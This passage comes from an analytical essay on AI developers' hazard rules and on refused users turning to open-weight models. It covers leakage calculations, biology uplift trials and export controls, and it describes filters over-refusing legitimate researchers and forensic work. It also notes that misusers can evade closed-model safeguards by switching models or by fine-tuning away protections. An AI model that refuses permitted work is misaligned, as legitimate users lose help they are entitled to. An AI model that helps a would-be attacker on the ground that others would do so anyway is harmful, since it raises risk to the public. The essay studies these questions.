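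The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2025, so a refused user would not choose any of them today. Pan and Xu also accessed the models through APIs, and their figures do not separate the effects of a model's training from those of any external filter. This distinction matters because a user who self-hosts a model avoids the developer's filter but is still subject to the effects of training. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" built into their weights.

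A user can therefore escape a hazard rule and run into political censorship. This matters little to the pharmacologist, because she can ask a Chinese model about snake venom and an American one about Tiananmen Square. Using both, she meets fewer restrictions than she would with either model alone. But she is still choosing among rules that Anthropic, Z.ai and the Chinese government wrote, and she has no say in any of them.

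Being able to switch models helps a user less when she cannot see the restriction. A refusal at least prompts her to ask elsewhere, but in Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model misidentified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Someone who had never heard of Liu might have no reason to look further. Refusals can also affect requests that seem unrelated to politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

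Some people will encounter this censorship without having chosen a Chinese model. By March 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission (Luong, 2026). Pan and Xu warn that companies abroad may unintentionally pass the censorship on through their own applications. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that the spread of Chinese models embeds party ideology in foreign systems even when nobody in Beijing acts. Pan and Xu's results support a narrower worry about censorship on questions of Chinese politics.

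A university or company that retrains a model on its own machines comes close to writing its own rule for that copy, but it has no say in what other people do with theirs.

### GLM-5.3 and the rules of open-weight developers

Some open-weight developers have begun to set their own hazard rules. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks after the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

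For those two weeks, Z.ai's arrangements looked much like Anthropic's. It had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). It also restricted the most sensitive functions for exploiting flaws to vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic. Once the weights came out in late August, Z.ai could no longer control how people modified or used the model. Axios reported that the company had acknowledged this limit in advance. The delay gave the vetted partners a head start in finding and fixing flaws, though two weeks is not long to repair widely used software.

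Z.ai also changed the licence. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. The new terms make one significant addition, according to an analysis by the Italian site Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*. A company that sells access to the model as a service and has group revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Everyone else has roughly the same freedom as under the MIT licence, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash uses the MIT licence itself. By 2 September, users had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

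Outsiders can't easily tell whether the review clause is a hazard rule. Z.ai might use it to make the largest cloud companies keep filters around the model, to bargain with them over money, or both. The clause offers weak protection against dangerous users, because someone whom a large host turns away can go to a smaller one that needs no review. But it still lets a company in Beijing set the terms on which the largest cloud providers may offer the model to their customers, who have given Z.ai no more of a mandate than they gave Anthropic.

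MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went further in December with its M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and would supply them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions". In the company's tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks and had chained flaws to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. DeepSeek had recently published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

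If MiniMax left these abilities out of the published weights instead of training the model to refuse, users could not easily restore them by self-hosting. It would then be harder for M4's users to escape its hazard rule than for GLM-5.3's users to escape theirs. The pharmacologist in Lagos would also recognise the eligibility test, because Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, and MiniMax is offering M4's restricted abilities only to Chinese ones.

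Open-weight developers are therefore starting to make hazard rules, but their power is greatest just before release, when they decide what to publish and when. The mandate problem applies to that decision too, because nobody asked the people who would bear the risk. Z.ai also cannot take back weights that turn out to be dangerous, whereas Anthropic can reverse a mistaken refusal the next day.

### Whether Beijing will restrict open releases

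The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He says they might welcome open releases because these put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help start-ups attract investors and talent, and undercut expensive American rivals. A developer short of chips also benefits when other people run its model on their own machines.

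Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness in AI with keeping it secure and controllable. President Xi Jinping called for both in a July 2026 speech, though some observers took his call to "encourage open source and openness" as settling the matter. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, since the state already watches online platforms closely and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger.

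Signs of tightening had appeared by the summer. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The same day, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts had warned that regulation might soon change. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models.

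The October proposal distinguishes between using a model and possessing it. According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), people overseas could still use a controlled model through a website, an app or a programming interface. But Beijing would oversee any transfer of the underlying technology or its deployment on foreign servers. Refused users would therefore keep the less valuable kind of exit, access to services in China under the developer's rules and Chinese law, while copies they could run themselves would depend on Beijing's approval.

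Days after the proposal, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Beijing therefore seems to want to screen open releases rather than ban them, and will probably allow most models while holding back some of the most capable. That would matter little for ordinary questions that closed models refuse, but a good deal for the hardest security work, where closed developers already have the least competition.

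Even a complete halt would not recall the weights that people already have. If open-weight models trail closed ones by L months when releases stop, and closed models keep improving, then t months later the lag is

L + t.

A six-month lag would grow to eighteen months after a year, unless developers in other countries filled the gap. GLM-5.3 would still answer the pharmacologist's venom question in 2028, but it would be less useful to an engineer defending a network against attacks that newer models had generated.

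### American efforts to close the exit

In Washington, the pressure comes from people worried about dependence on China. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The two Republican chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download one, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

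Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their recommendations are not law. A ban on the government's own use would be the easiest to justify, because the government would be choosing what runs on its own systems, as any customer does. A ban that covered contractors would go further. Depending on how Congress defined contract work, a university biologist whose laboratory has a federal contract might lose access to Kimi K3 and still face Claude's filter.

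Smalley reports that the committees examined three companies that used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These are the sort of customers who choose a model for its price, so refused users were not the main target. But a ban written with such companies in mind would also apply to a toxicologist who had switched to a Chinese model because Claude refused her questions.

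The chairmen also recommend building an American alternative, which would still let users leave closed models but steer them towards American ones. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). How much an American alternative would help users whose requests are refused depends on whether the American models that succeed are permissive, like Nvidia's Nemotron, or stricter, like Reflection AI's Beam.

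The chairmen also recommend punishing what they call illicit extraction. They cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. American developers have a fair complaint. But if such copying helps keep open-weight models only months behind, stopping it would lengthen the lag and make the exit worse for users, even without a ban on any model.

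### What export controls can reach

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how easily a government can withdraw a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. This single directive to one company made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks, including customers who had accepted every term and never triggered a filter.

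Two days after the order, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) advised readers to check whether their most important systems could fall back on a model they could host themselves, even a weaker one. GLM-5.2 was an obvious candidate, but Z.ai had announced it without yet making it available to download. People could use it only on Z.ai's service, and an open-weight model doesn't protect users against withdrawal until they have the weights.

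No directive could do to GLM-5.3 what the June order did to Fable 5. Khawam argues that once weights are public, export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A government can stop a developer before release only if the developer is within its reach. Washington could hold back a model from Reflection AI but not one from Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 even though the Commerce Department had already put the company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. A government can also regulate the hosts and download sites on its territory, the sale of the chips that large models need, and the organisations it funds or licenses.

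A government could hardly enforce a ban on using open-weight models against people who run copies on their own machines, so the ban would bind the most law-abiding users first. Legitimate users could lose their alternative to closed models while the people the hazard rule is meant to stop kept using open ones.

### What closed developers have asked for

The public record contains warnings from closed developers and some requests for regulation, but it does not show them seeking a general ban on open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a link to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not ask for a law in the post, which came weeks after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face.

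OpenAI had come closer to asking for limits in March 2025, when its proposals for the White House's AI action plan included a ban in allied countries on Chinese-made models that create security risks. The company later said it was not proposing to restrict people's use of models such as DeepSeek. OpenAI also has some interest in keeping open weights legal, since it publishes GPT-OSS.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Open-weight developers could comply with a duty to test models before release, but not with a duty to keep filters running and ban misusers, because they cannot do either on other people's machines. Applying the second duty to all developers could therefore amount to a ban on open weights.

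Closed developers also contributed to the House investigation. The committees consulted frontier developers, and the chairmen's foreword cites an unnamed American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Contributing evidence does not show that these developers asked for a ban, and the finding may be true even if it would hurt a competitor.

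### Losing the excuse, gaining a mandate

A closed developer might answer the mandate problem by pointing out that anyone it refuses can ask another model. If it also lobbies for a law that would remove the other models, that claim is true only until the law takes effect. Even before then, the developer can't use the claim to show that it needs nobody's authority for its rules, because it plans to keep them when users have nowhere else to go.

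A developer that seeks limits on open-weight models weakens its excuse that users can leave, but how much depends on the limits. A ban that covered only US federal contractors would leave the pharmacologist in Lagos free to use Kimi K3. A ban on publishing any model with advanced knowledge of toxins would take away the alternative she needs, even if a hundred other open-weight models could still help with her correspondence. A developer that supported the second ban could not tell her that its own filter was only a small burden because she could leave.

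Yet a public law that closed the exit might also give developers the mandate they lack. A pharmacist who refuses to sell morphine without a prescription does not need to defend the refusal by saying that customers can go elsewhere. The law binds every pharmacy, and few people think that makes it illegitimate. Similarly, a legislature could decide which biological and security work requires a verified user, or appoint an accountable body to decide, and apply the result to closed and open-weight models alike. Anthropic would then be enforcing a public rule, and people who thought it too strict or too lax could try to change it through their representatives.

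For that to work, the law has to cover the hazard rule itself. Much of the House chairmen's case against Chinese models is about dependence on Beijing. A statute that barred the models for that reason would leave users with fewer ways around Anthropic's biology filter, but it would give the filter no public authority, because Anthropic would still decide alone which questions about toxins to block.

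Even a carefully debated US statute could authorise a hazard rule only for people whom Congress represents. If Washington restricted open-weight models because it feared Chinese influence, and Beijing restricted them to protect its technology, the pharmacologist could lose her exit because of two governments that have no duty to hear her objections. Nigeria's legislature could adopt the same rule or reject it, but she could at least vote against legislators whose decision she opposed.

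## How much protection survives when users can leave

A closed developer without a mandate can still defend its hazard rule by its results. If the rule prevents an engineered epidemic, it greatly benefits the people who would have died, whoever authorised it. But would-be misusers can switch models as easily as the pharmacologist can, which weakens this defence. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* in July 2026 that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies, Anthropic among them, with control over their models, and that releasing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 would completely change this. In biology, SecureBio argues, even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

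As an argument against hazard rules, the objection has three steps:

1. People who want to cause mass harm can switch to an open-weight model when a closed one refuses them.
2. The hazard rule therefore prevents nothing.
3. A rule that prevents nothing cannot justify what it costs legitimate users.

The first step is mostly true and the third is hard to deny, but the second does not follow from the first. When Britain restricted the size of paracetamol packs in 1998, people could still buy from several shops, yet deaths from overdoses of the drug fell over the following decade. Someone who spends months planning an attack is probably more persistent than someone in a sudden crisis. How much protection survives depends on how much more persistent they are and how much help open-weight models can give them.

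### A simple calculation

Consider people who would use an AI model to cause mass harm if no hazard rule stopped them. Let c be the chance that one of them succeeds with an unrestricted closed model, o the chance with an open-weight model, and n the chance with no model. Let s be the share who switch to an open-weight model when the closed one refuses, including those who expect a refusal and go straight to an open-weight model. The rest carry on without a model.

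If nobody could switch, the rule would lower the average chance of success from c to n, so its full protection would be c − n. With switching, the average chance is s × o + (1 − s) × n, which is higher than n by s × (o − n). Leakage is the share of the full protection that this takes away:

leakage = s × (o − n) / (c − n).

The surviving protection is one minus leakage. The table applies the formula to 1,000 would-be misusers, with c at 2% and n at 0.5%. All the figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

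| Share who switch (s) | Chance with an open-weight model (o) | Attacks that succeed | Attacks the rule prevents | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 5 | 15 | 0% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 11 | 9 | 40% |
| 100% | 1.5% | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| 60% | 2% | 14 | 6 | 60% |
| 100% | 2% | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The rule prevents no misuse in the last row, where every misuser switches and the open-weight model is as useful as the closed one. In every other case it prevents some misuse, but less than it appears to, so the objection may still succeed. If B is the value of the rule's full protection and C is the value lost by imposing it, the rule is worth having only if (1 − leakage) × B is greater than C. At 40% leakage, B must be more than about 1.7 times C, and at 67%, more than about three times C. A rule that was barely worthwhile before good open-weight models existed may not be worthwhile now.

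Leakage can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If a new closed model raises c to 4% and nothing else changes, leakage drops from 40% to 17%, but the same 11 attacks succeed. The rule prevents more attacks because more would have succeeded with the new model if there were no rule.

Calculating leakage from averages can understate it, because the most capable misusers are probably the most likely to switch. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are skilled, with an 11% chance of success using the closed model, 10.5% using the open one and 5% using neither. For the other 900, the chances are 1%, 0.5% and zero. The averages are the same as before. If all the skilled people switch but only 500 of the others do, the overall share who switch is still 60%, but 13 attacks succeed instead of 11, and leakage is 53%.

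### Effort, detection and skill

The value of s depends largely on effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but identifies highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. Skill may matter less than this suggests because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), other people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A misuser may not even need an altered model, since some open-weight models rarely refused the dangerous questions in BioTIER.

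Real cases provide little evidence about s. The chikungunya group switched models, but nobody has shown that it intended harm, and a careful attacker who never tried Claude would not appear in Anthropic's records.

Misusers who switch to an open-weight model are also less likely to be noticed, because nobody can centrally monitor its copies. They therefore have a reason to switch even if the closed model answers them. A refusal can also backfire by driving misusers away from a monitored service. If monitoring foiled half the attacks that people planned with an unrestricted closed model, c would fall from 2% to 1%. With the other figures from the table's second row, 11 attacks would succeed if the developer refused, but only 10 if it answered and monitored users. Leakage would then be 120%. This example is a poor reason to answer questions about weapons, because it assumes that misusers are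 careless enough to use a monitored service to plan an attack and that investigators recognise them in time. It does suggest that refusals alone are not enough to judge a hazard rule by.

A misuser's skill affects c, o and n together. An expert may need little help from any model, so n is already high. A complete beginner may be unable to use good advice, so c is low. A model probably makes the most difference to people in between.

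Biologists disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together very different skills. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They conclude that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience.

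Automation could remove some of the need for that experience. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory, and helped when equipment failed. Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system, though the system lowers the expertise a user needs.

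### How close o is to c

The capability lag determines the distance between o and c, which varies with the task. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the top American models averaged 76.2% on the exploit-writing test, more than twice Kimi K3's score. The difference was much smaller on an earlier test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model at the time. DeepSeek and Kimi models from the same period did about as well.

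Models with similar test scores may not give an attacker similar chances of success. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Two models could both do very well on the easier questions while one was far better at the work an attack would depend on.

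An attacker also needs things that no language model supplies, such as materials, equipment and a way to avoid the police. If those requirements cut c, o and n each to a tenth of their former values, leakage stays the same because the factor of ten cancels out of the formula. But the rule prevents only a tenth as many attacks, while still refusing as many pharmacologists. Good controls outside the model can therefore weaken the case for a strict filter, even if they don't stop people from switching.

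### Trials of uplift

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that modelled the steps needed to reconstruct a virus, without being taught how to do them. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes.

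Participants in the AI group could use closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The usual safety filters were off, so the trial compared something close to c with n. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

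The trial's result was surprising because o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's authors recalls in an account from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Answering an expert's question is evidently different from helping someone who doesn't know what to ask. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

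If c really equals n, a hazard rule burdens legitimate users and prevents nothing, whether or not anyone can switch. But the trial was too small to establish that c equals n. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made things worse, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

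*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and chats, suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made inexperience at the bench look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan may have succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift, though nobody has yet published one on that scale.

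AI already made a large difference in 2025 on work that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems that could take up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts without AI on three of four question sets. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are of much the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. Almost 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, so part of a hazard rule's protection may be missing even before users switch to open-weight models.

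Anthropic ran two further trials for its Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, one on virology procedures and the other on catastrophic scenarios. Biologists with doctorates who had AI help produced better plans than those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. Planning is only the first part of an attack, and experts are a much smaller group than novices. Still, the result suggests that c was above n for some people by spring 2026.

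None of this evidence directly measures how much protection is lost when users can turn to open-weight models, which Hong and colleagues did not let participants use. Their trial does suggest that, in mid-2025, a filter could have prevented only modest uplift for beginners in a laboratory. Today's best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and well ahead of any model used in the trial. If the 2026 models described by Rodriguez and colleagues do give beginners substantial help, open-weight models will probably offer similar help soon after.

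Such help may raise the danger to the public by less than it raises novices' success in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the trial, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The researchers then asked respondents to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%, little more than double. The estimate included accidental outbreaks, which novices' skills affect less, but the respondents also seem to have thought that much of the difficulty of an attack lies outside the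 laboratory.

### What a delay is worth

Even if every misuser switches to open-weight models, a hazard rule on the best closed models keeps misusers some months behind the best available capabilities. The value of this delay depends on how fast the danger is growing. Suppose that the yearly risk of a catastrophe rises by 0.2 percentage points for each year of progress in the best model that misusers can use. With a lag of six months, the rule keeps the yearly risk 0.1 percentage points lower for as long as models keep becoming more dangerous at that rate. If progress stops, open-weight models catch up and the benefit disappears after six months.

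A delay is more useful if defenders can use it to remove the danger. AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Software is well suited to this because flaws can be patched. A company might use a closed model to find a flaw in March, publish a fix in April and see most customers install it by June. Those customers would remain protected against that flaw even after an open-weight model capable of finding it was released in August.

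Defenders do not always move so fast. Some hospital and factory equipment goes years without an update, and every new program can contain new flaws. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published fix, as the October experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed. Defenders can use the delay only if the closed model will help them. In July, Anthropic's models refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work, so the hazard rule held up the people it was meant to benefit. A developer that wants credit for giving defenders time therefore needs to grant trusted access quickly, to small organisations as well as large ones.

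A few months' delay helps much less in biology. The human body can't be updated like software, and a vaccine usually has to match a particular pathogen, which defenders may not know until people fall ill. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. Broader defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and cleaning indoor air, work against many threats at once, but they take years to build. A six-month delay might let a government finish a screening rule it was already drafting, but it would not be long enough to build most of the other defences.

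The delay may still be worthwhile, because one successful biological attack could kill far more people than the hacking of one company. But its value would come mainly from a few more months without the attack, and much less from repairs made in the meantime. The benefits of delay in software are therefore a poor argument for a developer's biology filter.

### One permissive release among many

Protection from a catastrophe is a public good, and economists distinguish public goods by how individual contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally assumed that a community receives the sum of what its members provide. Under his weakest-link rule, it receives only the smallest contribution, and under his best-shot rule, only the largest. A sea wall around a low island is a weakest-link good if each landowner builds one stretch,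 since the water comes in at the lowest point. Eradicating polio is another, according to a review of the economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, because it requires every country to take part.

Hazard rules seem to fit the weakest-link description. If ten developers refuse to explain how to make a weapon and an eleventh publishes a model that explains it, the ten refusals may provide little protection. The weakest link is the model that gives misusers the most usable help, which depends on how capable it is as well as how rarely it refuses. A small old model might answer every question and still leave a misuser no better off than a search engine would.

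The description is also too strict when some misusers don't switch or the open-weight model is weaker. In the table's second row, the closed developer's rule still prevents nine attacks even though a permissive alternative exists. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contributions matter most but higher ones still add something. Hirshleifer's weakest link is the extreme case. The weaker-link model describes hazard rules better for now, but they move towards the extreme case as s approaches 100% and o approaches c.

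For abilities that no open-weight model has yet matched, protection depends on the least strict closed developer. A strict filter at Anthropic achieves less if OpenAI or Google answers the same question.

The polio comparison also suggests the wrong remedy. Richer countries can pay for vaccination when a poor country wants to vaccinate its children but can't afford it. Z.ai already has the money and expertise to keep a model's weights private, but it needs a reason to give up the customers, reputation and influence that come with publishing them. Open release of a dangerous model therefore belongs with the problems in Barrett's separate chapter on "mutual restraint", where states agree on what they ought not to do. The hard part is getting every capable developer, or every government that controls one, to hold back when each would gain by going ahead.

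Developers might release too much even without such temptations. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, consider several people who care only about the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overestimates its benefits. Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a mistake and that each developer able to release a similar one has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this. With N developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

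1 − 0.9^N.

This is 10% for one developer, 41% for five and 65% for ten. It rises because more developers are making independent decisions, even though no developer in the example is careless or greedy.

The curse fits open release in an important respect, since nobody can undo a release. The curse also explains why restraint by most developers offers limited reassurance. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and MiniMax held back some of M4's abilities, but either company's caution could be wasted if a competitor with an equally capable model judged the risk differently.

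Real developers differ from those in the example in ways that both raise and lower the risk. Their commercial and national motives make a harmful release more likely than honest error alone would. But their judgements are not independent. If all ten read the same safety tests and draw the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken release stays much closer to 10% than to 65%. Government screening also lowers the risk. If Beijing and Washington each decided for all the developers in their countries, and no other country had any, there would be two decisions instead of ten, and the chance would fall to 19%. But this would give two governments power over everyone else, and the earlier objections about mandate would apply in full to that power.

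The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, replies that the paper concedes history does not clearly support such a principle. Many useful discoveries and reforms began with someone who ignored the consensus. The reply has some force for ordinary open-weight models, since a needless delay denies useful tools to millions. It is weaker for a model that gives real help with a pandemic weapon, because releasing it could do irreversible harm, while a delay that proves mistaken can be lifted the next month.

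The weaker-link account describes how much protection is left once a permissive model is public. The unilateralist's curse helps explain why somebody is likely to publish one.

### Authority that rests on results

Some philosophers base authority on what it achieves instead of on consent, which might seem to help a developer without a mandate. Joseph Raz gave the best-known account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first's instructions than by using her own judgement. On this basis, a patient may have good reason to follow the instructions of a doctor she didn't elect.

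The pharmacologist has a reason to develop a treatment and a strong reason not to help anyone make a weapon. On the science, she probably has little to gain from deferring to Anthropic's filter, because she knows more about venom than its designers do. The better argument for complying is that it helps keep the filter useful, since the developer will find it harder to pick out the few dangerous users if legitimate researchers routinely disguise their work to get past it.

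The strength of that reason depends on how much protection her compliance preserves. If nobody could switch, she would be helping to prevent 15 attacks in the earlier example. With 67% leakage, she would be helping to prevent five. If every misuser could get equally good help elsewhere, she would give up an answer without protecting anyone, although she would still have ordinary reasons not to lie. Raz also thought that an authority that coordinates people's conduct normally needs effective power over it. A developer lacks that power when its refusals no longer affect what dangerous people can do, however wise its rule would be if everyone had to follow it.

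On Raz's account, authority can vary by subject. Leakage varies by subject too. A developer may have a good claim to deference about an attack technique that only its model can carry out, and almost none about a toxicology question that a dozen open-weight models answer well. The first claim also weakens as open-weight models catch up. A rule justified by its results would need regular review, and the developer would have to drop restrictions that no longer protect anyone.

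In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed a more demanding standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders without a world electorate. Under one of their tests, comparative benefit, an institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. A biology filter with 40% leakage might pass this test if the only alternative were to answer everyone. It would look worse beside a check on orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop a dangerous customer whichever model the customer used. Safeguards outside the model, like this check, compare better with the filter as switching models becomes easier.

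This standard also requires more than results. Buchanan and Keohane want global institutions to have the continuing consent of democratic states, to be accountable, and to give outsiders the information they need to judge whether the institutions are doing their jobs. Closed developers could publish how many dangerous requests they refuse, how many legitimate ones they block by mistake, and how their estimates of uplift change when open-weight models improve. They cannot observe everyone who switches, so even candid developers could only estimate leakage. But without those figures, the public has to rely on developers' own claims about the results that are supposed to justify the developers' authority.

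## The argument that someone else will supply it anyway

A hazard rule that no longer protects anyone is hard to justify to researchers whose requests it blocks. Some people go further and argue that if a refused user will get the same help elsewhere, refusing makes no difference, so the developer does nothing wrong by helping. Arms exporters have long defended their sales in much the same way. Several AI companies have also written a version of this argument into their safety policies, which could one day lead them to loosen their hazard rules.

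### From no difference to permission

Suppose a man asks Claude for help with a toxin he means to use on people, and Kimi K3 would help him just as well. Whatever Anthropic does, he ends up with the same advice and the same chance of success. If helping him would be wrong only because of the harm it caused, and it would cause no extra harm, then Anthropic may help him. To show that Anthropic should help him, the argument also needs refusing to have a downside. It usually does, because a filter that stops the man will also stop a pharmacologist asking about venom, and the developer often can't tell them apart. But the argument has to justify helping the man, since helping the pharmacologist needs no special justification.

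In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the thing anyway, and the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He took consequences seriously, so he could not simply dismiss either excuse. If someone else really would do exactly the same thing, and the act has no side effects, its consequences give no reason against it. His main answer was that such cases are much rarer than people who use the excuse suppose.

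One reason is that substitution is seldom certain. Suppose Anthropic is 95% sure that the man would get equally good help elsewhere. If the help raises his chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, then answering him costs

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

lives in expectation. A developer that felt almost certain its refusal was pointless would still have a strong reason to refuse him.

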